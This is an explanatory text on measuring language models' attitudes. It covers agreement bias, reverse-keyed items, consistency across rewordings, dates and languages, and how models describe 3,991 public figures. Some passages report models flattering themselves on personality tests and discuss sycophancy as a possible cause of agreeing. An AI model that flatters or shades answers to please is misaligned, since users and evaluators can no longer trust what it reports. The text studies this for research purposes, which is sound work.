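For example, suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a midpoint of 3. It averages 4.2 on "X is trustworthy" and 3.8 on "X cannot be trusted". Its estimated attitude is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias toward agreeing is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. The first question alone would have shown approval 1.2 points above neutral, but 1.0 of those points came from the bias. If the model had averaged 1.8 on the second question instead, its estimated attitude would be 4.2 and its bias zero.

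A model that answers 3 to both questions and a model that answers 5 to both get the same neutral estimated attitude of 3. The second model has a bias of 2, and because the scale stops at 5, its answers would not show any approval it had. Researchers therefore need to report the bias next to the attitude.

Researchers also need to track which answers are already reversed. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an audit that compared models with people on questions including 13 reverse-keyed items. The file of human answers already had those items reversed, but the audit had not reversed the models' answers. The mistake roughly doubled the apparent gap between models and people on those items.

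### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues compared the 56 models with 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire. For each of five personality traits, they correlated F with R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F should have a low R, giving a negative correlation. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, the correlation should be positive.

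The correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Without the five models that never varied their answer, the models' correlations still ran from +0.55 to +0.74.

With ρ as the correlation, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is

(1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, the tendency to worry, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounts for 9 per cent of the variation between people and 84 per cent of the variation between models. Across all five traits, it accounts for 9 to 16 per cent in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models.

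This was a much larger version of an older finding. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their "agree bias", which is twice the b in Meyer and colleagues' model, was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4, against an average near zero in people. All the models they tested tended to agree, but some of the 56 later models tended to disagree. Meyer and colleagues think this makes sycophancy an unlikely cause, since a trained tendency to please should push every model towards agreeing.

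The 81 to 90 per cent figure describes differences between models, so it doesn't mean that most of any one model's answer is bias. If every model disliked X equally, θ would be the same for all of them, and bias would account for all the variation between them even though the dislike was real. This didn't happen with personality, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale. But it could easily happen with social groups, which several companies' models rank in similar ways.

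The results also depend on which models were sampled. Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and many of these were small. Across the personality and risk tests that had both kinds of item, the open-weight models had an average bias of 0.48, compared with 0.23 for the other ten, which were proprietary models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The figure for the average human was 0.09, though averaging over thousands of people lets individual biases cancel out. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones.

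These tests measured personality and willingness to take risks, not attitudes towards a person or group. Some items, such as "I like to go to parties", have no obvious answer for a chatbot, so a model may answer them out of habit. Habit might matter less for questions about Nigeria or Elon Musk, because the training data usually contains a great deal about them. The bias was indeed larger on the risk tests (0.51) than on the personality tests (0.30), and Meyer and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains more about personality tests. Results also vary between questionnaires. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, got very stable scores from eight models on a survey that includes reverse-worded items. The method therefore carries over to attitudes towards people and groups, though the percentages may differ.

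### Why high consistency was misleading

Before this, many researchers had reason to think that personality tests worked on models. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which closed-choice tests reached a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8. Alpha is the standard measure of internal consistency, or how well a test's items agree with one another. Its formula is the one given earlier for the reliability of an average of k policy questions, with r as the average correlation between items.

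A high alpha shows that the items have something in common, but that may not be the trait. On a test with only forward items, where agreeing always raises the score, a model's tendency to agree or disagree shifts its scores on all the items in the same direction. The items therefore correlate strongly even if no model's answers depend on their content. Adding more forward items raises alpha further because the longer test measures this bias more precisely. Averaging many questions made the public's policy opinions look less random, but it only removes errors that point in different directions, so it doesn't remove this bias.

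Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 scales and tasks with different shares of reverse-keyed items. When all or nearly all the items were forward-keyed, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. When forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were balanced, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha dropped as low as −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' consistency but only −0.41 with people's.

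When Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed personality items without negation, the correlations between F and R hardly changed. This is evidence against the objection that the models had misread the negatives, which are common in reverse-keyed items and which language models handle unreliably.

The same arithmetic lets a researcher manufacture a profile, deliberately or by accident. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, and the researcher reverses those answers before averaging, the score comes to

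θ + (1 − 2p)b

For the model with an attitude of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0, the choice of items gives these results:

| Share of items that are reverse-keyed | Apparent attitude towards X |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| A quarter | 3.7 |
| Half | 3.2 |
| All | 2.2 |

A yea-saying model appears to trust or distrust X depending on which questions the researcher picked. A company could get a flattering report by asking such a model only positively worded questions about itself, and a rival could get a damning one by asking only negatively worded questions. When Meyer and colleagues scored each model separately on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the two profiles differed substantially, even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

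### Saying no, or always giving the same letter

The bias may be towards saying "no" rather than towards agreeing. Braun put thousands of questions about legal texts to five models, first as a choice between two labels (such as "valid" and "void") and then in yes-or-no form. On the English questions, GPT-4o picked the label equivalent to "no" 37 per cent of the time, but answered "no" 63 per cent of the time in the yes-or-no form. The other four models shifted in the same direction.

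Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the results for a third wording, "Do you disagree that…?", do not fit this well. In that wording "no" means agreement, so GPT-4o would have answered "no" 63 per cent of the time if it had kept to its original choices, but it did so only 43 per cent of the time. A tendency to reject whatever proposition the question contains would explain both results. Legal questions have right answers, so the models may behave differently when asked for an evaluation. If they reject propositions about people in the same way, they will reject both "X is trustworthy" and "X cannot be trusted", and b will be negative.

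In a forced choice, a model may habitually favour a letter or position. Asking with the options in both orders cancels out this habit, but can also make it look like neutrality. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times with the options in one order and all 20 times with them swapped. It had chosen each option half the time, as a model with evenly balanced values would.

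Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often the letter a model usually picks stays the same when the options swap places. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the same letter on 61 per cent of the dilemmas when they used Anthropic's subscription software, 39 per cent when they connected to the model directly, and 22 per cent when they also let it reason first. An indifferent model would keep the same letter on about 34 per cent by chance. So if a model splits its choices evenly between saving Japanese and American lives, researchers should check whether its usual letter changed with the swap before concluding that it values the two equally.

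### Mirrored statements about countries and groups

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, applied reverse keying to disputes between the United States and China. One statement held that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the reversed version swapped "preserve" and "undermine". They scored answers from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). Reversing the statements moved the average scores of Mistral Small and Qwen3.6 Plus by the same amount. But averaged across the two framings, Mistral scored 0.05, indistinguishable from neutral, and Qwen scored −0.73. Mistral was also the most likely of the 11 models to agree with whatever statement it was given.

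The same group extended the method to hiring and the workplace. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, gave ten models mirrored statements in 12 languages, again scoring answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). With a midpoint of 0, the estimated lean is (F − R)/2 and the bias is (F + R)/2. Applying these formulas to some of the published averages gives:

| Model and first statement | First statement | Mirror statement | Lean towards first statement | Bias |
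|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: male managers tend to be more effective than female managers | −2.00 | −0.98 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2: candidates with an employment gap perform as well as those without | +1.71 | −1.85 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Kimi K2: same statement on employment gaps | +0.61 | −1.05 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B: same statement on employment gaps | −0.21 | −1.27 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick: a five-day week benefits organisations more than a four-day week | +0.51 | +1.10 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

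Llama 4 Maverick agreed both that five days are better than four and that four are better than five, which is a clear case of yea-saying. GPT-5.2's answers on employment gaps showed the opposite pattern, a strong lean with almost no response bias.

Nine of the ten models rejected both the claim that female managers are more effective and the corresponding claim about men, and they rejected the claim about men more firmly. *BiasLab* describes the models as partly endorsing the claim about women, but it publishes the scores for mirror statements with their signs flipped. The table here restores the original signs.

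Someone who thinks men and women manage equally well should reject both claims about managers, so a model that rejects both need not be answering from habit. GPT-5.2 had almost no response bias on employment gaps, so a general tendency to say no is unlikely to explain its answers about managers. The formula counts its apparent belief in equality as response bias because both statements can be false. The two statements about employment gaps cannot both be false, so Qwen3-235B's average rejection of both is harder to defend. A pair of comparative statements needs a third alongside it, such as "male and female managers are equally effective".

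Kimi K2 rejected the claim that people with employment gaps perform worse than people without them more strongly than it endorsed the claim that they perform as well. Either question alone would have made its view look weaker or stronger than the average of the two. A mild habit of disagreeing with statements could cause this difference, and so could caution. *BiasLab* notes that its researchers know of no published study establishing whether the two groups perform equally well once hired. A careful respondent might therefore hesitate to affirm that they do, but still firmly reject a claim that disparages one of them.

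Belief in equality doesn't fully explain GPT-5.2's answers about managers either, because a model with that belief should reject both claims equally firmly. GPT-5.2 may lean slightly towards female managers, or it may have learned to emphatically reject "men are better managers" as a familiar sexist claim without learning a similar rule for the reverse. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study of the United States and China, noting that a readiness to agree with particular content would look exactly like conviction.

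### Comparing two targets

Researchers often want to know whether a model prefers one target to another, and then a shared bias matters much less. Say a model averages 4.2 on "X is trustworthy" and 3.4 on "Y is trustworthy". If its bias is the same in both cases, it cancels:

F(X) − F(Y) = (θ(X) + b) − (θ(Y) + b) = θ(X) − θ(Y)

The gap of 0.8 would then reflect the targets, however prone the model is to agree. A tendency to agree regardless of the target can't produce a ranking of countries, because it would raise every country's score by the same amount. It can shrink a real gap, though, if the better-liked target's score reaches the top of the scale.

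In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) split 74.9 million word ratings by ten open-weight models into four parts: the rating the models shared for each word, a fixed offset for each model, each model's own response to each word, and noise. A model's offset is the same for every word, so it cancels out when researchers compare that model's ratings of two words. The models' own responses to each word accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, but only 4.8 per cent for valence, or how positive or negative a word is.

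Valence is the closest of Kriegmair and Wulff's scales to an attitude, and the models largely agreed on it. A study of differences between models can therefore miss attitudes they share. Most people are disgusted by cockroaches, and their disgust is real even though it is common. But the models rated words, not people or groups, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these ratings predict how models behave.

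The cancellation also fails if the bias depends on the target. A model might agree more readily with statements about a celebrity than with statements about an ethnic group, because its developer trained it to be careful about ethnic groups. Suppose the model with the gap of 0.8 also averages 3.8 on "X cannot be trusted" and 3.0 on "Y cannot be trusted". Its estimated attitude is then 3.2 towards both, but its bias is 1.0 for X and 0.2 for Y. The whole gap came from the difference in bias, which we could not have detected from the forward question alone.

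Reverse-keyed items don't detect a habit of giving favourable answers. A chatbot that speaks well of everyone will agree that X is trustworthy and disagree that X cannot be trusted, so it passes the test. The nearest evidence comes from models describing themselves. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4 shifted its personality scores in a flattering direction by 0.81 points. Reverse-coding all the items reduced the shift to 0.38 points.

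Comparing targets can catch this habit, because a model that flatters everyone should flatter Y as much as X. Researchers therefore need four averages, from forward and reverse-keyed items about each target:

θ(X) − θ(Y) = [(F(X) − R(X)) − (F(Y) − R(Y))] / 2

If a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 1.8 on the reverse-keyed ones for both X and Y, the difference between the two targets is zero. The answers about X look like a clear positive attitude on their own, but the model approves of Y just as much. If Y is an invented person, like the invented countries suggested earlier, the approval of X probably has little to do with X.

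## Agreement across repeats, rewordings, dates and languages

Suppose a researcher corrects for a model's habit of agreeing and still finds that it rates X 0.8 points above Y. That result comes from one set of wordings, in one language, on one day. To learn whether it describes the model, the researcher has to change each of these conditions separately, because disagreement means something different in each case:

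| What the researcher changes | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and runs the same prompt again | The model spreads its answers over several evaluations, and chance picks one |
| The wording, but not the meaning | The evaluation depends on particular words as well as on the target |
| The date | The weights, the system prompt, the search results or the target's circumstances have changed |
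| The language | The translation altered the question, the model uses the answer scale differently in that language, or it evaluates the target differently there |

Rewording a question is a fair test only if the meaning stays the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to share the same task, content, answer format and scoring. "Is X trustworthy?" and "Would you lend X money?" don't meet this condition, since someone could sensibly answer them differently. Wording that favours one side doesn't meet it either, and instead tests the model's resistance to pressure.

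### How much of an answer is about the target

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in a set of answers according to where it comes from. Suppose a model rates many targets, using several wordings and several runs of each. Some wordings may lower every target's rating by the same amount, but this doesn't affect comparisons between targets. The remaining variation has three parts:

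- T, the differences between targets that hold across wordings
- W, the target-by-wording interaction, meaning that particular wordings favour particular targets (asking whom the model "admires" might help scientists more than bankers)
- E, the leftover noise, which includes the luck of each draw

If the researcher averages over p wordings with r runs of each, the reliability of a target's average rating is

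T / (T + W/p + E/(pr))

Say the shares are 0.30 for T, 0.20 for W and 0.50 for E. A single answer then has a reliability of 0.30. An average over 10 wordings with 5 runs each has a reliability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02 + 0.01), or about 0.91. The way the researcher spends those 50 answers matters a great deal:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 |
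| 50 | 1 | 0.96 |

Repeating one wording cannot raise the reliability above 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, because repeats don't average out the interaction. Fifty wordings give slightly higher reliability than ten, but with only one run of each, the researcher can't separate the interaction from the noise.

The model's average preference is stable even though its answers to individual users vary. If the underlying ratings of two targets differ by a typical amount (one standard deviation of T) and the errors follow a bell curve, averages over 50 answers (10 wordings with 5 runs each) put the targets in the right order about 99 per cent of the time. A user who asks once about each target gets the right order only 68 per cent of the time. The average matters more for a system that screens thousands of job applicants, where a small lean adds up, while the single answer matters more to someone who asks once.

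Single answers from people can be even less reliable. *Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (Zheng, 2024) applied the same theory to students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who answered eight questions on subjects such as immigration and affirmative action in five surveys between 1996 and 2000. Among white students, a single answer had a reliability of 0.20, and averaging 40 answers across several questions and surveys would raise it to 0.83. The figures for Asian American students were 0.08 and 0.65.

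Reliability was lower for the Asian American students mainly because they disagreed less with one another, with a variance in underlying opinion of 0.15 against 0.45 in the other group. The leftover noise was almost identical in the two groups (1.55 and 1.56 on Zheng's scale). Reliability compares real differences with noise, so it falls when there are few real differences. A model that regards all nationalities equally would have a T close to zero, and so a very low reliability, even if its answers hardly varied. Researchers therefore need to publish T, W and E along with the ratio.

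*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a similar formula to plan audits of the brands that models recommend. It treats the choice of model as another source of variation, which shows whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both. Adding models helps establish whether chatbots in general favour a brand, but it doesn't make the result for any one chatbot more reliable.

### From unstable answers to a correlation of 0.99

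In early research, models' stated values seemed to change with almost anything. In 2023 Shu and colleagues found that trivial changes to the end of a question, such as an extra space, greatly changed personality scores. The models they tested had at most 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested larger models, including GPT-4o and several with 34 billion parameters or more. They used GPT-4 to help write some 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, formats and languages. The large models were at least as consistent as 165 human participants, but were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete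 reversal, Llama 3 scored 0 across related questions on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia.

The comparison with people slightly favours the models. For multiple-choice questions, Moore and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to each option instead of sampling answers. A model that gives "yes" a 60 per cent chance under every paraphrase therefore counts as perfectly consistent, although two users could easily get opposite answers. People had to choose one answer, so any wavering counted against them. Using probabilities is a good way to measure the effect of wording because it removes random variation from sampling, but users still see that variation in the answers they get.

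More recent models are consistent even when researchers sample actual answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, then repeated it with every item reworded, running each version ten times. Across 32 average scores (eight models on four scales), the original and reworded versions correlated at r = 0.99 and typically differed by 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

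The gap is more informative than the correlation. Every model scored highest on the "enticing" scale, so the 32 averages would have correlated to some extent even if the eight models had been identical. Averaging at least 50 answers for each score also raised the correlation. By the reliability formula for a scale with six items and ten runs, a correlation of 0.99 is compatible with a reliability for single answers from roughly 0.6 to above 0.9, depending on how much of the error comes from noise and how much from wording.

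A second survey in the same study compared individual answers to 42 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as human nature and morality. On average, two runs of the same model chose different options 13 per cent of the time, and two different models did so 22 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5's answers differed between runs on only 5 per cent of questions, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's differed on 21 per cent, almost the average rate for two different models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues shuffled the options before every run, so some of these differences may reflect a preference for a position in the list.

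The 0.99 therefore doesn't contradict the older findings of instability. The models are newer and mostly larger, and the figure describes averages over many answers. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, though. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) tested whether 15 models kept their political opinions under rewording. Only six passed more than half of the tests, and one of those had just 3 billion parameters.

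These questions were all about policies, values or the state of the world, not particular people or groups. Moore and colleagues found that models are less consistent on controversial topics, so a model's ratings of Donald Trump may well be less stable than its ratings of the world's safety.

### The same question on a later date

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models nearly every day from July to November 2024. This produced more than 16 million answers, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025).

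Some questions asked which candidate was the most trustworthy, the most divisive and so on. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored how far each answer pointed to Trump, Kamala Harris or Joe Biden. Cen and colleagues excluded the noncommittal part and rescaled the three scores to add up to 100. Over the whole period, the models linked Trump most strongly with words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". They linked the two about equally with "trustworthy" and "competent".

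Biden's scores were lower after Harris became the Democratic nominee on 5 August, on every trait except "incompetent". Most of his loss on "compassionate" and "likable" went to Harris, and most of his loss on "competent" and "trustworthy" went to Trump.

Trump's scores could have risen without the models coming to trust him more. Suppose a model's scores for "trustworthy" are 30 for Trump, 30 for Harris and 40 for Biden. If the model stops counting Biden as a candidate, rescaling the other two scores to total 100 gives each 50, so Trump gains 20 points even though the model evaluates him as before. Rescaling wouldn't explain why the gains were uneven. A change in when the models gave a definite answer might, since more than 40 per cent of answers on every trait were noncommittal. Cen and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the nomination.

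The study was better designed to detect changes in the models. Eight of the 12 models had no internet access, and some questions concerned only the past, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. News can't explain a lasting change in how an offline model answers. One such change appeared in GPT-4o's answers around 2 October, when OpenAI replaced the May version of the model with the August version.

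Another jump, on 3 September, affected several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Cen and colleagues could not explain it. New weights are an unlikely cause for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the team had requested a fixed, dated version. They also switched to a different version of a Perplexity search model the same day, so something in their own software may have changed then.

Cen and colleagues looked for changes over time by measuring how similar the texts of the answers were, not how favourable they were to anyone, so some of the jumps they found were not changes of evaluation. When asked to predict Harris's and Trump's shares of the vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began its refusal with "It's not possible to accurately predict" before 3 September and with "I apologize, but I cannot predict" afterwards. Similar small differences across many questions were enough to produce a jump.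 An apparent change in the search-enabled version of GPT-4o in mid-October probably occurred because more of its answers were cut off at the length limit.

Answers also varied when nothing seemed to have changed. Cen and colleagues set the offline models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. At that setting, a model should always pick the most probable word and so give the same answer each time. But when they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro about recent stories that might affect the election, it brought up the business dealings of Biden's son on one date and Biden's age and handling of classified documents on another. The study asked each model each question only once a day, so it can't show whether two answers on the same day would have differed as much. Anyone tracking a model's attitude needs several runs on each date, because a difference between July and October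 is weak evidence of a change unless it exceeds the usual variation within a day.

Changed search results and changed facts are hard to separate, because a chatbot usually learns new facts through search. A researcher could save the pages that a chatbot retrieved about Harris in July and in October, then give each set to both the July and the October version of the model:

| Result | Likely cause |
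|---|---|
| The October version rates her higher from either set of pages | Changed weights or instructions |
| Both versions rate her higher from the October pages, which report new facts | Changed facts |
| Both versions rate her higher from the October pages, which report the same facts more warmly | Changed retrieval |

This has to happen before the developer withdraws the older version. Lopez-Sola and colleagues lost access to Qwen3 235B, one of their eight models, in October 2026, before they finished testing it.

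A rating can change with the facts without being unstable. In the expectancy-value model, news can change the beliefs (b) behind an attitude without changing the values (e). If someone thinks less of a politician after the politician is convicted of fraud, that doesn't show their earlier opinion was a non-attitude. The same is true of a chatbot, provided it would lower its rating of any other politician convicted of fraud by a similar amount.

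### The same question in another language

Changing the language can alter results more than rewording does. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. This 62-statement questionnaire scores economic views from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and social views from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 on the economic axis in English but only −0.9 in French.

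When the language changed from English to Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairs of models reversed their order, depending on the language and axis. Some of these reversals mean little because the two models had scored almost the same in English. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis.

A poor translation could have caused the differences, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues had a machine translate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French again. The new Spanish version differed from the official one on 55 of the 62 statements. They also reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back. The economic scores shifted as follows, with positive numbers meaning further right than in English:

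| Model and language | Official version | New translation | Reworded in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, French | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-3.5, Spanish | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.2, French | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

With the new translations, 12 of the 13 shifts that hadn't depended on just a few statements kept their direction and still didn't depend on just a few, so the official translations can't fully explain the shifts. Rewording changed the results more. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish disappeared, and Qwen-2.5 showed a new shift to the left. A different political test also found differences between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction.

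Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that such scores are specific to a combination of model, language and questionnaire, and reject the idea that a model holds different political beliefs in each language. This seems right for GPT-3.5 in Spanish but less obviously right in French, where its score shifted by at least 2.5 points in every version of the questionnaire. However, GPT-3.5's answers to the two French translations had a correlation of only 0.83, while most models were above 0.93. It may have responded less to the content of the statements in French, which would tend to pull its score towards the middle.

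Weeber and colleagues found much less variation. They tested their six most consistent models on 239 statements from European voting guides in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Overall political stance did not differ significantly between English and any other language, though the models favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian. Selecting the most consistent models probably reduced the variation, since a model whose answers change when a statement is reworded is also likely to answer differently when it is translated.

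### Measurement invariance

Comparing scores across languages assumes that the questionnaire works in the same way in each of them. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Position* (2025) gives the standard definition, which in terms of attitudes and languages is

F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

Here x is the answer, θ is the attitude, g is the language and F is the distribution of answers. Once we know the attitude, also knowing the language should not help us predict the model's answer.

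The assumption can fail to different degrees. Suppose an average rating depends on the attitude through a straight line:

x = ν + λθ + ε

The starting point ν is the general level of the ratings, λ is how strongly they respond to the attitude, and ε is noise. In English, let ν = 0 and λ = 1, and let the model rate X at 4.2 and Y at 3.4. If ν is 0.6 lower in French, perhaps because the model agrees less readily, the ratings fall to 3.6 and 2.8. The rating levels are no longer comparable between the two languages, but the gap between X and Y is still 0.8. If λ is also halved in French, the gap shrinks to 0.4, even though the model's attitudes are the same in both languages.

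If λ is positive and both targets share the same ν and λ, changing ν or λ cannot put Y above X. A reversal between two targets that exceeds the noise is therefore much better evidence of a real difference between languages than a change in level. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found reversals between models, and each model may have its own ν and λ in French. These reversals show that an English ranking of models may not hold in French, but they don't show that any model's attitude differs between the two languages.

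Failing this test doesn't show that a model has no attitudes, because human questionnaires fail it too. *GYROval* (2026) notes that a widely used index of people's "emancipative values" is not invariant across countries, and that some researchers, including the index's creator, think the strict requirement is excessive.

### One attitude measured badly, or one for each language

When a model rates someone higher in French than in English, it may have a single attitude that at least one of the questionnaires measures badly, or it may have a different attitude in each language. These explanations lead to different predictions:

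| Test | One attitude measured badly | A different attitude in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many independent translations | The gap between languages shrinks | The gap remains |
| Compare several targets | Ratings shift together and keep their order | Some targets move past others |
| Switch to a different kind of question | The gap changes size or direction | The gap remains |
| Train the model to change its view, in English only | The view changes in every language | The view changes mainly in English |

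The first test still needs reverse-keyed items in each language, because averaging over French translations won't remove a response bias that appears in all of them.

Weeber and colleagues tested whether training a model in English changes its opinions in four other languages. They trained two models on statements from English-language party manifestos, rewarding left-wing answers in one version of each model and right-wing answers in another. Half of the rewarded answers agreed with the statement and half disagreed, so the models couldn't succeed just by learning to agree. The models' opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. If the models had kept a separate set of opinions for each language, the English training should have had little effect in the other four.

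This is the best evidence for an attitude shared across languages, but it comes from two small models, five closely related languages and policy questions. It shows that a new opinion spreads between languages, but not that the models' original opinions were shared.

There is also a possibility between the two explanations. Zaller and Feldman argue that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and the language of a question could affect which considerations a model draws on. A model may have learned quite different things about a French politician from French newspapers than from American ones. It would then give reliably different ratings in the two languages despite having a single store of considerations, perhaps by repeating the politician's reputation in each.

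A developer who wants to remove a bias against some nationality needs to know whether the model has one attitude across languages or several. If it has one, training in English may be enough to correct the bias in every language. If it has several, the same training could remove the bias from English test results while users in other languages continue to see it.

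## Reporting a reputation and holding an evaluation

A model that only repeats a politician's reputation could pass most of the tests described so far, because a stable reputation produces stable answers. If its training data are full of complaints that a senator is dishonest, it may call the senator dishonest in fresh conversations, under many wordings and in several languages. It will also disagree with a reverse-keyed item that calls the senator honest.

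A model that speaks badly of someone may be reporting what other people think ("many voters distrust her"), stating facts that most readers will find damning ("a court convicted her of fraud"), or evaluating the person ("she is a disgrace"). Evidence could refute the report or the factual claim, but not the evaluation.

The report and the evaluation should also change in response to different news. If voters come to trust the senator although no new facts have emerged, the report has to change but the evaluation doesn't. If an appeal court overturns her conviction, an evaluation that rested on the conviction should improve, even if most voters still think she is guilty.

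### A murderer, a divisive politician and a stranger

Nearly everyone condemns the serial killer Ted Bundy, and even a bare list of his crimes reads like a condemnation. So a hostile answer about him doesn't show whether the model is repeating his reputation, stating facts or evaluating him. A better test would use someone who was wrongly convicted and later cleared, but whom much of the public still believes guilty. A model is likely to speak badly of this person if it repeats reputations, but not if it evaluates people on the facts.

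Donald Trump has no single reputation for a model to repeat. A model can say "About half of Americans dislike him" without taking a side. His supporters and critics can agree on a fact and evaluate it differently, like the two readers of Roose's article, so facts don't settle how to evaluate him either. But a model can still favour one side through its choice of facts. A description with four paragraphs on Trump's criminal trials and one on his election victories could be entirely true and still suggest that its author dislikes him.

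If a user asks about a private person the model has never encountered, the model has no reputation to report and no facts to state. Any evaluation must come from the wording of the question, from details the model has made up, or from stereotypes about the age, sex, class or ethnicity that the person's name suggests.

### Descriptions of 3,991 people

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, tried to measure models' evaluations without asking for them. In November and December 2024 they gave 19 models the names of 3,991 people with some political relevance, from heads of state to comedians. They prompted each model in whichever of the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) it supports.

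Buyl and colleagues first used the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a person's name, such as Edward Snowden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Snowden's career, his leaks and his flight to Russia, and noted that some people consider him a hero and others a traitor. The researchers then opened a new conversation with the same model, showed it the description as something "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five labels, scored from 0 ("very negative") to 1 ("very positive"), and it chose "neutral".

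This approach avoids some of the problems of forced choices. People do ask chatbots about public figures, and the model can write a balanced description without having to pick a side.

Buyl and colleagues first tried more direct versions, but according to their 2024 preprint, models often refused when asked to evaluate a person from a moral perspective. Moving the rating to a new conversation greatly reduced refusals, apparently because the model took the text to be somebody else's. Models that were reluctant to evaluate Snowden would readily report how an unnamed author had evaluated him. The method relies on this difference, because the model itself wrote the text.

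Buyl and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each description with the person's Wikipedia summary to check that it was about the right person. They discarded the 14.26 per cent of descriptions that didn't match or were refusals. For example, the Chinese model Baichuan 2 described Dmitry Pavlov as a physiologist known for his work with dogs, evidently confusing him with Ivan Pavlov, and without the check Dmitry's rating would have been based on a description of Ivan.

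They then removed answers without a usable rating, and people whom fewer than half the models could describe in a given language. This left 257,417 of the original 307,307 answers. Google's content filter blocked Gemini's description of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so these checks may have removed some of the people whom models would have portrayed most negatively.

### Differences by language and developer

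Most ratings were positive or very positive. Answers in English, French and Spanish were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and environmental protection. Answers in Arabic were relatively favourable to advocates of free markets, those in Chinese to supporters of China, and those in Russian to critics of the West. *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, which covered 250,000 politicians in seven languages, found that models' stances depended heavily on the language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found much the same with policy questions.

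The developer's region mattered too. Western models were especially favourable to people associated with minority rights, equality and peace. Models from Arab countries were less favourable to them, but there were only two such models, Jais and Silma, both fairly small. Region and language are also hard to separate, because a model's region affects which languages it supports and how much of its training text is in each.

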